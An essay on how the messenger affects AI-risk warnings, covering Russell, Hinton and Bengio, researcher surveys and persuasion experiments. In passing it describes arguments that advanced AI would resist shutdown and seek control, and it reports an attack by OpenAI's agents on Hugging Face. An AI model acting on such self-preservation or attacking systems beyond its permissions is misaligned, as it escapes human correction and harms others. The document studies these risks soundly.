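Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. "More than 25 years" could mean 30 years or 3,000, and someone who expects a disaster in 2060 may still want to prevent it now. But their own figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. In Slate Star Codex's breakdown, the most cited researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the full sample. So the choice of experts did matter, as Etzioni suspected, though 8 per cent is still worrying.

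In November Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said Bostrom had accepted his apology. He was courteous to Russell but said they still differed on many details. The exchange resembles what Thürmer and colleagues found in their experiments, where a critic's identity affected personal attacks more than it affected agreement. But one exchange is weak evidence of that pattern, especially as Etzioni was eventually courteous to Bostrom too.

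### How far Russell moved the field

Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019 with an endorsement from Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner. Pearl wrote that the book had made him a "convert" to Russell's concerns, and that "unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI". CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quoted the endorsement in its launch notice, *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). The endorsement is unusually direct evidence that a senior researcher cared who was giving the warning. But publishers print endorsements to sell books, and Pearl credited the book as well as its author.

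Bengio also endorsed Russell's *Human Compatible*, calling machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend" a fundamental challenge. The endorsement does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind since 2018, because a machine can misread an instruction without threatening anyone's survival. He began warning publicly about extinction in 2023.

In his 2020 Slate Star Codex review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Scott Alexander valued the book partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served that purpose before, but Alexander considered Russell "a more domain-relevant expert". Alexander was already sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, so his review is better evidence of how the movement hoped Russell's reputation would help than of whether it did.

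In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences to take the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 352 replied. The survey included the passage from Russell's Edge piece, attributed to him. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) presented the same passage to a new sample and received 738 replies, some of them partial.

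| Researchers' view of the problem Russell described | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not real, or not important | 30% | 18% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| Important or very important | 34% | 37% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Less valuable to work on now than other problems | 63% | 40% |
| More valuable to work on now than other problems | 8% | 27% |

In 2016, most respondents accepted that Russell had identified a problem worth taking seriously, but most also thought working on it could wait. No one knows how much Russell's name helped, because nobody received the same passage under Bostrom's name. The passage also came without a counterargument, and about four in five of the researchers invited did not reply to either survey.

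The rise between the two surveys is more informative, because Russell's name and words were the same both times. Something else probably changed researchers' minds, unless his reputation had grown or a different kind of researcher was answering. AI had improved a good deal by 2022, though the second survey closed before ChatGPT was released. But the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in both years.

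### Why he did not persuade more people

The best-supported explanation is that AI was weak at the time. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 researchers described the misunderstandings they thought were behind people's concerns about AI. The most common answer, from 18 per cent, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Only 9 per cent blamed fiction.

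Russell did not say the danger was close either. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, he gave a timeline of about eighty years, which he called considerably more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the review, took Russell to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem. A researcher could agree with all of that and keep working on image recognition, so some of the apparent indifference to Russell may have been agreement with him.

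Another explanation is that Russell had made his name outside deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which was producing the exciting results. A researcher who joined the field to work on deep learning later recalled in a memoir that colleagues wrote Russell off as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the approaches that came before machine learning took over. The researcher, who was already worried about extinction in those years, wrote the memoir more than a decade after Russell first spoke out, so hindsight may have sharpened the memory.

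A statement from the time gives it some support. In January 2020 the blogger at Bayesian Investor described an impression of Russell as "a bit too academic", and had guessed that people would do better to read a deep learning textbook that Bengio co-wrote. However, the blogger was not an AI researcher and came to regard Russell as a moderately good authority. LeCun and Bengio also debated AI risk with Russell on Facebook in 2019, which suggests that they thought his views worth discussing.

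Russell's links with the outsiders may also have lost him support, though there is little sign that researchers held them against him. He defended Bostrom in print, and his co-author Dafoe was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, FHI, which noted this when it announced their article. Pearl plainly did not hold these links against Russell, since he praised him by contrasting him with outsiders.

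According to a summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell thought that arguments dismissing the risk persisted largely because of tribalism, with researchers seeing concern about AI as an attack on their field. This explanation fits the experiments on group criticism, but it was also convenient for Russell, whose own warning had met resistance.

Many researchers may not have known the arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a later survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. It is unclear which came first, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

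Bostrom reached some of the people who mattered most despite being an outsider. AI Impacts quotes Dario Amodei as saying in July 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, that he could see no reason in principle why the "Nick Bostrom style of fear" could not come true. Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, said in 2018 that much of what worried Bostrom came down to technical questions "we have to get right". Both men were trying to build general AI and expected it to be powerful, which may have made them receptive to a philosopher's warning. Researchers who thought such machines were centuries away had little reason to heed even Stuart Russell, who co-wrote their textbook.

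## What machine learning researchers said when given AI risk readings

Ng, Etzioni and LeCun were prominent and chose to comment in public, so their reactions may not be typical of their field. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns approached ordinary researchers instead. They picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences in 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and paid them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each introduction.

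Gates and Burns chose fairly short pieces, many of them written for machine learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman were machine learning professors, and John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI. Russell's piece was *Of myths and moonshine*, written for Edge in 2014. Paul Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The eighth item was a talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, about what AI researchers think of the risk.

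Participants scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table lists the authors from most to least preferred overall. The numbers are ranks on each scale, and authors with the same rank had similar scores.

| Author | Subject | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | How AI changes as it grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
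| Gates | AI researchers' views of the future | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman | Why language researchers should take up safety | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Schulman | Common arguments about alignment | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Russell | Machines with the wrong goals | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano | Current alignment research | 4 | not given | 4 |
| Cotra | Why alignment could be hard | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carlsmith | Existential risk from power-seeking AI | 5 | 3 | 5 |

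In their written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* quotes Steinhardt on this divide. According to Steinhardt, engineers start from problems that existing systems already have, while philosophers think about very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments. Bostrom's paper-clip machine is one such thought experiment.

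### Author, style and content

Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers, which suggests that it mattered to them who wrote a text. But the ranking can't show how much, because every reading had a different author, style and message. Steinhardt wrote technically for his colleagues, but in these posts he made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment. Carlsmith's talk was openly about existential risk. If participants simply disliked that subject, they might have ranked the readings in much the same order without knowing who wrote them.

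The public also responds poorly to warnings about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the strongest. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of researchers in the summer of 2024 what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. The most common answer, malicious use, came from 11 per cent. But a researcher who worries most about fraud may still think extinction is possible.

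Neither a reading's subject nor its author fully explains the ranking. Gates's talk ranked second, though it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and came from outside the field. It may have done well because it reported the opinions of the participants' own colleagues. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, but Gates doubted that this mattered much, since they were happy to criticise the material. Russell ranked no higher than Schulman despite his standing in the field, and Christiano ranked below both despite having done influential machine learning research.

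The pilot also didn't measure persuasion. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with a text, but Gates and Burns did not ask whether it had changed their minds. Someone could agree with everything Steinhardt wrote about growing models and carry on as before. One reader of the results pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have received the highest ratings.

### Swapping the names

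Another reader suggested isolating the messenger's effect by giving researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped, a method Hovland and Weiss had used in 1951. Some would then read Cotra's essay under the name of a machine learning researcher they admired. The reader suspected that people call a stranger's claim "speculative" or "philosophical" when they would find it deep coming from someone they respect. If so, Cotra's essay should draw fewer of those complaints under Steinhardt's name.

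Gates replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to run the experiment, but thought it fairly safe to assume that status was important, partly because of the pilot results. Those results don't support that much confidence, because the pilot could not separate the effect of status from that of content.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on machine learning researchers since. The closest is a 2025 experiment on 2,142 Americans that varied whether news about AI's environmental impact was good or bad and whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. This design separates the source from the content, but the participants were members of the public and the news was not about catastrophe.

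A name-swap experiment would need far more people than the pilot had. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each version of the text needs about 15.7/d² readers. Detecting an effect as large as the one Thürmer and colleagues found on personal attacks (0.50) would take about 63 readers per version, and detecting one as small as their effect on agreement (0.22) would take about 325. With two versions and one researcher in ten replying, the experimenters would have to write to about 6,500 people to detect the smaller effect. That is feasible, since O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 and got 4,260 usable responses. It may be harder to find texts that well-read participants won't recognise, and famous researchers who will lend their names to them.

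It is also unclear whose names to use. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored highest, averaging above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook. Trusting an organisation to shape AI is different from believing its warnings, but the answers suggest that a scientific society's name might help a warning more than a company's.

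### Longer conversations

Gates had already interviewed 97 researchers at greater length in February and March 2022, 92 chosen from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML and five recommended informally. Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Fifty-five interviewees accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation. Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

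The researchers responded better than laboratory studies of outside critics would suggest, although Gates was asking for opinions and not accusing anyone. The percentages come from interviewees' own reports, with no comparison group, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs does not necessarily mean they became more concerned about AI.

Interviewees who thought general AI would never arrive were less likely to accept either argument. Gates's team suggested a fellow AI researcher with a strong technical background might be the best person to talk to such sceptics. That is plausible, but Gates conducted every interview, so the team had no results from a technical interviewer for comparison.

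*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is an account by someone closer to the field. Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen in Germany, and he had discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, mostly other doctoral students. This count includes everything from short chats to invited talks.

Hobbhahn was the speaker in all of these conversations, so differences between them point to causes other than the messenger. Academics took him less seriously when he began with extinction than when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what a neural network is doing. Many of the conversations turned to extinction anyway after about half an hour. Even then, he found it more persuasive to say that there were plausible arguments and that experts were highly uncertain than to say "We're all gonna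 die".

Professors and postdoctoral researchers were the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn had talked to only a handful of professors. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports a similar pattern in AI Impacts' data, where researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. Hobbhahn also noticed that the conversations became easier over the years. He attributed this partly to AI's progress and his improving pitch, but added that he might also have gained trust by becoming more senior.

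Two of his other observations suggest that the source matters. Academics tended to take papers seriously, even before peer review, but not blog posts. He also found that Cotra's arguments about how deep learning could go wrong usually worked well in conversation, although Cotra's essay finished second from last in the pilot. The arguments may have sounded better coming from another machine learning researcher, but a speaker can also answer objections as they arise.

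Even academics who agreed with Hobbhahn that AI safety was a major problem rarely changed what they worked on. They knew AI safety was a small field that many academics did not take seriously, and moving into it could damage their careers. Hearing the argument from someone more eminent would not have removed that risk.

### Readings assigned at random

Field's survey improved on the pilot by assigning readings at random. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship. About 10 per cent replied, giving a sample of 111. Two-thirds of the sample were academic researchers and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. People already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

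Nearly all respondents knew the basics of machine learning, but many did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The same was true of 63 per cent for "instrumental convergence", the name for Russell's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running. The paper's abstract says only 21 per cent "had heard of" the term, but in the full results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

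Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence is fairly weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Many participants also accepted instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

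Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. One passage was Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*. Another was by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about several technologies in 2000. The third, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a vivid account of how AI might advance in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a control because it did not mention general AI or existential risk.

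None of the passages clearly changed what participants believed. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and they responded to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the WIRED article. They rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four. It had ranked in the middle in the pilot, so it may have come first here partly because the other passages were weaker.

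Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. By the formula above, a comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about d = 0.85, more than twice the largest effect on agreement in the experiments with outside critics. Asking each person twice makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but Field could still easily have missed a modest advantage for Russell. The passages also differed in content, so even a clear advantage for Russell would not have shown that his name was responsible.

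The written objections Field selected for the paper mostly concern the reasoning. One participant complained that the passage would "extrapolate naively from a graph", and another that it offered drama without evidence. A third, apparently responding to Aschenbrenner, compared the argument to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The comparison was rude, but the participant also argued that matching the number of neurons in a brain does not guarantee human-level intelligence, an objection that would apply whoever had written the argument.

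### A live audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear a well-known outsider. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded.

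| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers clearly moved towards concern. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two moved away from it, but two people are too few to establish a trend (p = 0.25). Participants rated their expertise by how much they had heard or read about existential risk from AI, so someone could answer "expert level" without having trained a model.

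Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares's case and had little to learn from it. Soares also co-wrote this study of his own talk, so he has an interest in finding that it worked, although the paper openly reports the experts' result and the small numbers.

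The Harvard audience was far from typical of AI researchers. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Everyone heard the same speaker, so the survey cannot show whether the experts would have responded differently to Russell.

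## Hinton and Bengio change their minds in 2023

Few people are more clearly insiders in AI than Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Most of what AI builders now make rests on their neural network research, and neither had warned publicly of extinction before 2023. If AI researchers listen more to insiders, they should have taken these two more seriously than Soares or Gates. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so researchers had another reason to change their minds in the same months.

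### What Hinton said

Hinton had worked on neural networks for about fifty years. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that for 49 of them he believed brains were better. He worried about autonomous weapons and fake news but had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". Then PaLM, a language model at Google, explained to him why a joke was funny. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than human intelligence, partly because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it immediately.

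Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. The New York Times broke the news on 1 May 2023. Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving: he found the technical work harder at 75, he thought anyone inside a company censors himself, and he wanted to praise Google's conduct and said this would be "much more credible if I'm not there".

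Two days later he told a conference that he was "sounding the alarm", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He worried most that someone would let AI systems create their own subgoals, and that the systems would soon find control useful for almost any purpose. Russell had made much the same point in 2014. Hinton had no solution, and he told Lazarus there was no chance of a pause because China would not stop.

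### What Bengio wrote

Bengio gave his own account in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument "intellectually", but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed to him "decades to centuries away", and he thought it was hard to design safeguards for a machine nobody could yet describe. Ng had said much the same in 2015.

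When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its mistakes reassured him. GPT-4 was better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks, and he suspected that OpenAI had achieved this mainly by using more computing power and data. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs.

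This account counts against the view that the messenger is decisive. Russell was a respected colleague, and Bengio read and endorsed his book, yet he carried on with the same research. He changed course because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They gave him no new argument about control, but they removed his main reason for setting Russell's argument aside, which was that the danger was far off. Someone who had never encountered that argument might not have drawn the same conclusion from a chatbot.

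Bengio also said that changing his mind was hard because accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his life's work. He thought people in that position tend to look for reassuring arguments. If he is right, some builders will resist the warning no matter who delivers it.

The press made both men sound more remorseful than they were. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton regretted his life's work, quoting his remark to The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. The same week, he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets". The BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that.

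### Expertise, conversion and testimony against interest

Persuasion research links three features of these warnings to credibility: the speakers are recognised experts, they changed their position, and they spoke against their own interests.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define a source's expertise as how closely people expect its reports to track what later proves true. They define bias separately, as how far and in which direction people expect the reports to miss. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has perfect expertise and a bias of two kilos. Hinton's reputation for expertise rests largely on having been right about neural networks when most of the field thought them nonsense. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker gives this as a reason Hinton is important. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), the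 host went through Hinton's technical work before asking about the end of humanity, so that listeners would take Hinton's predictions "with much greater seriousness".

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied how people interpret unexpected statements from a speaker. Students read a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some learned that the candidate had a pro-business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others learned that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. The speech persuaded more readers when it contradicted their expectations, because they could not attribute it to his outlook or his wish to please his audience.

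The experiment separated the suspicion that a speaker's outlook has distorted what he knows (knowledge bias) from the suspicion that he knows the truth but has a reason not to report it (reporting bias). A change of position weakens the first suspicion. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for about twenty years, so a researcher could attribute his latest warning to habit, but habit was not a plausible explanation for Hinton's warning in May 2023.

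Converts themselves have been studied less. For *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), Lyons, Hasell and colleagues showed Americans clips of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and then came to support them. He was more persuasive when he described his change of mind than when he only made the case for the crops. The advantage came from viewers finding his argument stronger rather than finding him more credible, perhaps because a convert has to explain what was wrong with the old view, as Hinton and Bengio both did.

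Listeners are less likely to suspect a speaker of reporting bias when he argues against his own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, gave people an argument about how much power courts and prosecutors should have, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal was ineffective when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. The result applies only loosely to Hinton, who already had plenty of prestige and so had less to gain from speaking against his interest.

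It is also unclear how much either man gave up. Hinton left a post at Google, but he was finding the work hard and had sold his company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. He also did not attack Google. He expected his praise of the company to be more believable once he had left, which shows a speaker anticipating that listeners will suspect reporting bias. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no job at a large technology company to resign from. He stood to lose the belief that his work had done good, and in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

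AI builders may respond less to such cues than the public does. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave readers two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Readers who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. People who work on AI every day resemble those readers more than they resemble a radio audience, although the study tested likability rather than expertise.

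### Whether AI builders followed them

Politicians and the press responded at once. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton said he received a request to talk every two minutes after he announced his resignation, and he planned to share his views with Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House.

Builders who credit either man with changing their minds are much harder to find. Bengio comes closest, having praised a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May 2023, which explained why machines that matched human intelligence would soon exceed it. Computers can pass on what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, who exchange about 39 bits of information a second in speech. But Bengio had signed the pause letter in March, before Hinton went public, so Hinton's public warning cannot have started Bengio's change of mind. Bengio also cited the talk for its argument, which he could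 check for himself.

Hinton's warning did not persuade some people who had good reason to listen to him. Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and Hinton had invested in his company, Cohere. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Gomez complained of fearmongering that "relies on extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also rejected the warning. Hinton told Lazarus that Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then OpenAI's chief scientist, was "quite concerned" but did not think OpenAI would solve the problem by stopping its research.

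Andrew Ng, who had dismissed the danger as remote in 2015, discussed the risks with Hinton in June 2023. That October he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Hinton answered on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat of extinction. He was appealing directly to the fact that his testimony went against his own interest, but there is no sign that this persuaded Ng.

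Signing a public warning is weak evidence that Hinton or Bengio influenced the signer. Fortune (2023) reported that in late May 2023 Hinton headed a list of hundreds of experts who signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed, but all three had taken the danger seriously for years. Less prominent researchers may have found it safer to sign beneath two Turing Award winners, but nobody appears to have asked them whether that was so.

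AI Impacts repeated its 2022 survey in the autumn of 2023, after both men had spoken, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2022 researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 the date was 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was still 5 per cent.

If many researchers had deferred to Hinton and Bengio about extinction, the second figure should probably have risen. The measure is imprecise because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the later survey drew on more conferences. The surveys also can't separate the two men's influence from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Still, researchers seem more likely to have noticed how fast AI was improving than to have adopted Hinton's view of where it would lead. Hinton himself did not claim to have persuaded researchers. In March 2026 he said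 that the endgame of AI was not top of mind for them or for the companies, according to Fortune (2026).

Hinton and Bengio may also have helped by making the subject respectable. *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* is an online discussion from October 2024, the month Hinton won the Nobel prize. Its participants already followed the debate. The person who started it had "updated very little" on the views of either Hinton or LeCun, and guessed that people cited Hinton mainly for outreach. Someone replied that Hinton's concern was better evidence that worrying "isn't silly" than that it was correct. That could matter to academics like those Hobbhahn met, who agreed with him but feared for their careers. A survey of how likely they thought extinction was would not measure this effect.

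### Building neural networks and forecasting their effects

Someone can understand neural networks very well and still be a poor judge of how they will affect the world. Hinton's subject is close to the question of whether machines could come to outperform people. But nobody has a record of success in predicting whether such machines would take control, or what governments and companies would do about it, so nobody has much expertise on those questions in Birnbaum and Stegner's sense.

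Hinton's record on easier questions is mixed. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years. He has since admitted that he was too early by a factor of two or three, according to Stellar Moments, a website that summarised his BBC interview. But in April 2025 he told CBS that AI had developed faster than he expected, as Nolan (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

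Bengio concedes much of the objection. He wrote that AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments, but on this question they have to reason more like social scientists, without past experience of machines smarter than people. He thinks this uncertainty calls for precautions, but that scientists should still avoid claims they can't support.

Hinton qualifies his probabilities so heavily that they are hard to treat as forecasts. When Lazarus pressed him for a number in 2023, he first refused. He then offered, "in a very sloppy way", a rule he attributed to Pascal, that with two alternatives and very little understanding one should say 50 per cent. The rule's result depends on how one counts the alternatives. If survival under human control and survival under machine control count separately, it gives extinction one chance in three.

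By December 2024 Hinton had raised his figure from 10 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent within three decades, according to the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet (2024). In his CBS interview the following April he gave the same range for the chance that AI takes over, but called it a wild guess. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post he said that "we don't know how much of a risk it is". He has also attributed such estimates to temperament. The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz quotes him as saying that optimists guess too low and pessimists too high, while mildly depressed people are usually right, and that he was now mildly depressed.

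Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the 10 to 20 per cent figure as unscientific. Hinton replied in October 2026 that the number was only meant to convey a serious risk. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, he said nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison works only if the figure is at least roughly right, since people do board buses with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing. Hinton's reputation can therefore make the number seem more precise than he says it is.

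### Hinton as a spokesman

By late 2026 Hinton had made warning people his "main mission", as he says in Nick Holt's documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which TheWrap reviewed. According to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, he also says in the film that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he feels a duty to use it fully for this cause. When Holt asks whether humanity is doomed, Hinton says he really doesn't know.

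He spoke to the Guardian in early November 2026, before a screening. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him as saying that he was not a "doomer" and that "we're still in control". He compared that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He predicted that a "Chernobyl" would follow that year or the next, such as a cyberattack that caused a large blackout or froze the financial system for a week. People can check this forecast by the end of 2027, unlike his estimate for extinction.

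He also said that he believed Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understood the risks and preferred the money. In 2023 he had mostly described a race that no company could leave without losing ground. The experiments on group criticism suggest that listeners will resist an accusation like this more than a forecast, particularly now that Hinton no longer works for an AI company. Listeners in 2026 also expect him to warn about AI, so Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's experiment implies that each new warning should carry less weight than his first.

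Hinton did not seem to expect warnings alone to be enough. He thought a disaster like Chernobyl might finally make people pay attention, and when the Guardian asked whom he meant, he named world leaders other than Donald Trump.

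## Dissenters inside machine learning and the black sheep effect

Being an insider does not always help someone who breaks with a group. If AI researchers judge dissenting colleagues more harshly than outsiders, as the black sheep effect predicts, Hinton may have lost more of their respect with his warning than Bostrom did with a similar one.

### The Belgian experiments

José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens published three experiments on the effect in 1988. *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) describes the first. Belgian participants used a series of evaluative scales to rate a likable, neutral or unlikable person who was either Belgian or North African. They judged their compatriots more extremely in both directions, rating a likable Belgian higher than a likable North African but an unlikable Belgian lower than an unlikable North African.

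Marques (1988), in *Categorização social, identidade social e homogeneidade de outgroup*, recounts the other two. In May 1985, English football supporters started a riot at the Heysel stadium in Brussels in which about 40 people died. The experimenters asked Belgian students to imagine that the culprits were either Belgian or German, and to rate them on traits taken from the next day's newspapers. Students judged the Belgian hooligans more harshly than the German ones, regardless of how much they knew about football.

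In the third experiment, students judged someone who had either followed or broken a norm. When the norm applied to both groups, the person's group made no difference. The black sheep effect appeared only when the norm was specific to the students' own group. By analogy, AI researchers should judge a dishonest colleague about as harshly as a dishonest philosopher, because everyone is expected to be honest. They might be harder on a colleague than on a philosopher for predicting catastrophe without experimental evidence, if they expect only fellow researchers to have such evidence.

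### Why groups turn on their own members

Marques saw the effect as an indirect way of favouring one's own group. People usually protect their group's image by thinking well of its members. This is difficult when a member has undeniably behaved badly, but they can still protect the image of the other members by treating him as an exception. Coull and colleagues call this symbolic exclusion.

If that is right, the people who care most about the group should be the harshest. Coull and colleagues tested this on 63 psychology students, who read about four psychotherapists while listening to a recording about Andorra. Three were good at their job, and the fourth interrupted his patients and mixed up their records. Students who identified strongly with psychologists judged him more harshly than other students did, and a quiz on Andorra suggested that they had put more effort into reading about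 him. But the students did not judge a bad practitioner from any other profession, so the experiment does not show that an outsider would have fared better.

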